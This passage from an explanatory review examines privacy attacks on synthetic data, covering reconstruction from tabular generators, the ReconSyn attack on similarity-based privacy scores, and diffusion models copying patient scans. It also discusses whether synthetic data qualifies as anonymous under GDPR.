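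The three best attacks scored within three points of each other on any one table, while the random forest's score ranged from 16.0 to 52.3 depending on how the owner had produced the table. Golob and colleagues conclude that the generator matters far more than the attack, but this is true only among good attacks. On the cell-suppressed table, logistic regression, a simple method, scored 17.3, while looking up the most similar records scored 55.7. An owner who tests a table with one weak attack could badly underestimate the risk.

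Adding noise made MST's tables safer only when ε was below about 10. The random forest scored 24.1 at ε = 10 and hardly more at ε = 1000. Five other differentially private methods levelled off similarly. Golob and colleagues attribute this to the limited patterns these methods can represent. MST works from pairs of columns, so even with almost no noise it loses patterns that involve many columns at once.

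The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. When scored on the same hidden columns each time, the random forest's average score across all the tables rose from 12.5 with three known columns to 28.0 with six, but only to 30.7 with ten.

Using a larger dataset made records harder to reconstruct from some tables and easier from others. When Golob and colleagues increased a set of diabetes records from 1,000 people to 100,000, the random forest's score fell from 75.1 to 47.7 on TabDDPM's table, because the diffusion model memorised less about each person. On the cell-suppressed table, the score rose from 58.6 to 87.1. Fewer combinations are rare in a larger dataset, so the owner deletes a smaller share of the records and publishes more of them unchanged.

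### Telling a memorised record from a good guess

An attacker who correctly infers a professor's income may have recovered that professor's record, or may just have learned what professors earn. To distinguish these cases, Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people in the training set and on similar people outside it. The attacker knew every value in a person's record except whether their income was high, so guessing would score 50. Each training set had 1,000 people.

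| How the owner produced the table | People in the training set | People outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

The synthetic tables from Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal about the same amount about people outside the training set. Synthpop's table reveals hardly more about people in the training set, so leaving them out would have barely reduced their exposure. TabDDPM's table reveals 13.5 points more about people in the training set than about those outside it, which is evidence that the diffusion model memorised some of their records. Only the three largest gaps between the two groups in the results table are statistically significant.

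As with GPT-2, a small average gap does not rule out memorisation of a few records. Suppose a generator memorised ten of its 1,000 training records completely and learned only general patterns from the rest. The attack's success on those ten people might rise from 72% to 100%, but the average over all 1,000 would rise by only about 0.3 points.

Golob and colleagues also looked at who was most exposed. On TabDDPM's table, the 10% of people whose known columns were most unusual had scores 3.4 times as high as everyone else's. Native Americans, who made up 1.1% of the records, had scores seven times as high as white people's. Few synthetic rows resemble someone with a rare combination of traits, and those few may all derive from that one person. MST spread the risk much more evenly.

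Golob and colleagues conclude that under cell suppression the risk falls mainly on the majority, because it deletes most of the rarest records. Their figures only partly support this. Native Americans scored low, but Black people scored about twice as high as white people, and people with unusual values in the known columns scored 2.3 times as high as the rest.

Looking only for copied rows would miss many exposed people. Golob and colleagues ranked TabDDPM's 10,000 training records by two membership scores: the distance to the nearest synthetic row and how well the attack could reconstruct the record. For about a third of the records, one score was above its median and the other below. The distance score tended to pick out ordinary people whose records had a near-exact copy in the synthetic table, while the reconstruction score tended to pick out unusual people whose records had no such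 copy.

### Records recovered through privacy scores

These attacks start with part of a person's record, but *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attack, ReconSyn, that needs no known columns or similar data. However, a published table alone is not enough for ReconSyn. The attacker must be able to generate new data from the trained model, and to submit datasets to the owner's privacy check and see the scores.

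Such checks are common in commercial software. Of twelve companies that Ganev and De Cristofaro reviewed, five relied on them and did not offer differential privacy. The owner trains the generator on half of the real records and holds back the other half. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training half than the held-back half is. An exact copy of the held-back half would therefore pass, even though publishing it would expose half of the people in the real data.

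The scores also leak information about the training half. In a made-up example, the software reports the average distance from the submitted rows to their nearest training records, where distance is the number of columns that differ. The attacker submits one guess along with 99 copies of a common row whose distance is known to be 1. If the average is 1.02, the 100 distances add up to 102, so the guess differs from its nearest training record in three columns.

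ReconSyn first generates many rows in the sparse parts of the data, where the unusual people are, and uses the scores to find exact matches. For near misses, it changes one column at a time. If a change increases the distance to the real record, the original value was probably right. Otherwise, it tries other values until the distance falls.

Ganev and De Cristofaro tried to reconstruct real records from synthetic data produced by five generators. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of unusual training records recovered across the five.

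| Dataset | By generating and checking rows | After correcting near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Census extract, few columns | 96–100% | Not needed |
| Census extract, all columns | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Larger census table | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 80–99%, to within one pixel |

Most of the leak came from the scores. On the smallest census extract, Ganev and De Cristofaro replaced the generator with one that picked each column's value at random, and the attack still recovered about 79% of the training records. Only about 100,000 different records are possible in that extract, so an attacker can guess records and check them using the scores. Training the generator with differential privacy did not help, because the scores still came from comparing each guess with the real records.

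ReconSyn is strong evidence against releasing precise privacy scores, but weak evidence that a synthetic table reveals its training records. In the test closest to an ordinary data release, the attacker had one synthetic dataset and one set of scores. On the smallest extract, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records, and at most 32% of its guesses were correct. It recovered none from the other datasets.

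### Copies of patients' scans

Synthetic images can reveal training data, even without any scores, if some of them are copies of real images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models on four collections of medical scans. They generated the same number of scans from each model as were in its training set, as a hospital might if it were releasing synthetic scans in place of real ones.

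They first trained another network to recognise copies. It learned to give a scan and its altered versions similar lists of numbers, and different scans dissimilar ones, so it could spot a copy that the generator had flipped, rotated or slightly brightened. They then measured how similar each training scan was to its closest match among real scans not used to train the generator. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these matches exceeded, and counted a synthetic scan as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above that threshold.

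The table shows the results for MONAI, one of two kinds of model used on the three-dimensional scans and the only kind used on X-rays.

| Scans | Number in the training set | Training scans copied | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries (CT) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knees (MRI) | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brains (MRI) | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

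The last column is higher because the models copied some scans several times. For the coronary arteries, about 200 of the 242 synthetic scans were copies of about 98 real ones. On average, the diffusion models in the study copied 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of their synthetic scans were copies.

Ordinary resemblance explains only a little of this. Dar and colleagues ran the same test on real scans that the model had not trained on, and the test wrongly flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays. The threshold is less reliable for the arteries and knees. For the arteries, for example, they set it using matches among 58 unseen scans but then looked for matches among 242 synthetic ones, and a larger pool will contain closer matches by chance.

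Two experts graded random samples of the flagged copies. They confirmed nearly all of the 25 artery images as copies, and judged 16 or 22 of them, depending on the expert, to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness. They judged only 6 or 13 of the 50 X-rays to be exact. Most of the others lacked small vessels or foreign objects that appeared in the original. Under a strict definition of extraction, the X-ray model therefore leaked much less than the table suggests, although a scan without one small vessel may still identify a patient.

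An outsider could not repeat this search because it compares the synthetic scans with the training set. Someone who already has a patient's scan could still look for a match among the published synthetic scans. An attacker with no real scans could look for images that recur in the published set, much as Carlini and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion, but Dar and colleagues did not test this.

As the training set grew, the model copied a smaller share of the scans but a larger number of them. With every scan used equally often in training, the X-ray model copied about 2,700 of 5,000 scans, 3,300 of 10,000 and 3,500 of 20,000. Part of the increase may come from generating more synthetic scans for the larger sets. Training on randomly flipped and slightly rotated scans reduced the share of X-rays copied from 32.6% to 5.6%. It helped much less with the arteries, where the share fell only to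 36.0%.

Dar and colleagues conclude that latent diffusion models memorise more than other generators, but their results only partly support this. A GAN trained on the X-rays produced reasonable images and no true copies. On all three sets of 3D scans, however, a model combining an autoencoder with a transformer copied a larger share of the training scans than either diffusion model did.

An earlier experiment with a GAN was more encouraging. In *A deep learning approach to private data sharing of medical images*, Sun, Plawinski and colleagues (2023) trained the model on 7,832 images of vertebrae from a clinical trial and assumed that its owner would release only synthetic images. They could not reliably tell training images from unseen ones by measuring how close each was to the nearest synthetic image. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the same kind of comparison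 missed most of the leakage from Chen and colleagues' GAN trained on 20,000 faces.

### Whether synthetic data is anonymous

Owners can share synthetic data far more freely if it is legally anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply only to information about identifiable people. Generating this anonymous data from real patients' records still counts as processing personal data.

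*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes three risks that regulators consider when judging whether data is anonymous: that someone could single out one person, link records about the same person, or infer facts about that person. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wants the risk to be "sufficiently remote" rather than zero, and recommends imagining a motivated intruder with reasonable skills and resources.

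The main argument for calling synthetic data anonymous is that its rows do not correspond one to one with real people. For this reason, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has called re-identification virtually impossible. Synthetic data is also useful. Fernandez, Pinaya and colleagues (2024) found in *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* that synthetic brain scans could supplement or even replace real ones when training software to outline tissues and tumours.

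Data owners who distrust generators may instead publish real records with the rare ones removed, which is often worse for privacy than releasing synthetic data. In Golob and colleagues' tests, this kind of table was the most exposed. Several of the generators they tested showed no detectable memorisation.

Ganev and De Cristofaro match three legal risks of synthetic data (singling out, linkability and inference) to kinds of attack. One can test for singling out by checking whether adding or removing one record changes the output of the model or its privacy check. Membership inference tests for linkability, attribute inference tests for inference, and reconstructing a whole record is relevant to all three risks. Because such attacks have succeeded against many generators, they conclude that synthesis does not make data anonymous without further protection.

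This is a convincing objection to a blanket rule. Dar and colleagues' scans show that publishing a generator's output alone can expose patients, but not that every synthetic dataset fails the legal test. Ganev and De Cristofaro accept that whether a dataset passes depends on context and that the law sets no universal limit on an attack's success rate.

They also argue that the assessment should cover the model and not just one dataset, because many companies now let customers query the model as often as they like. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that coordinates national regulators, takes a similar view in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the Board asks assessors to consider direct access to the model and to use up-to-date attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. The Board does not specify which attacks to run or how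 much the attacker should know. If a hospital publishes one folder and keeps the model private, attacks on the folder are the more relevant test.

Inference is the hardest of the three risks to apply. Any accurate table lets people infer that professors tend to earn more than cleaners, so a ban on all inference would rule out useful data. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore count only what the data reveals about a person because that person's record was in the training set. Golob and colleagues measure this directly by comparing people inside and outside the training set. A correct guess about someone's illness can harm them even if it comes only from general patterns, but leaving their record out would not have prevented the guess.

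Ganev and De Cristofaro consider differential privacy the best basis for a claim of anonymity, because it limits the effect of every record, including unusual ones. But there is no agreed value of ε that makes data anonymous, and they note that many deployed systems use values between 1 and 20. At ε = 20, the definition allows one record to make an outcome about 485 million times as likely, so the data's owner would have to rely more on tests with actual attacks than on the guarantee. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, but the added noise tends to distort outliers and small groups the most.
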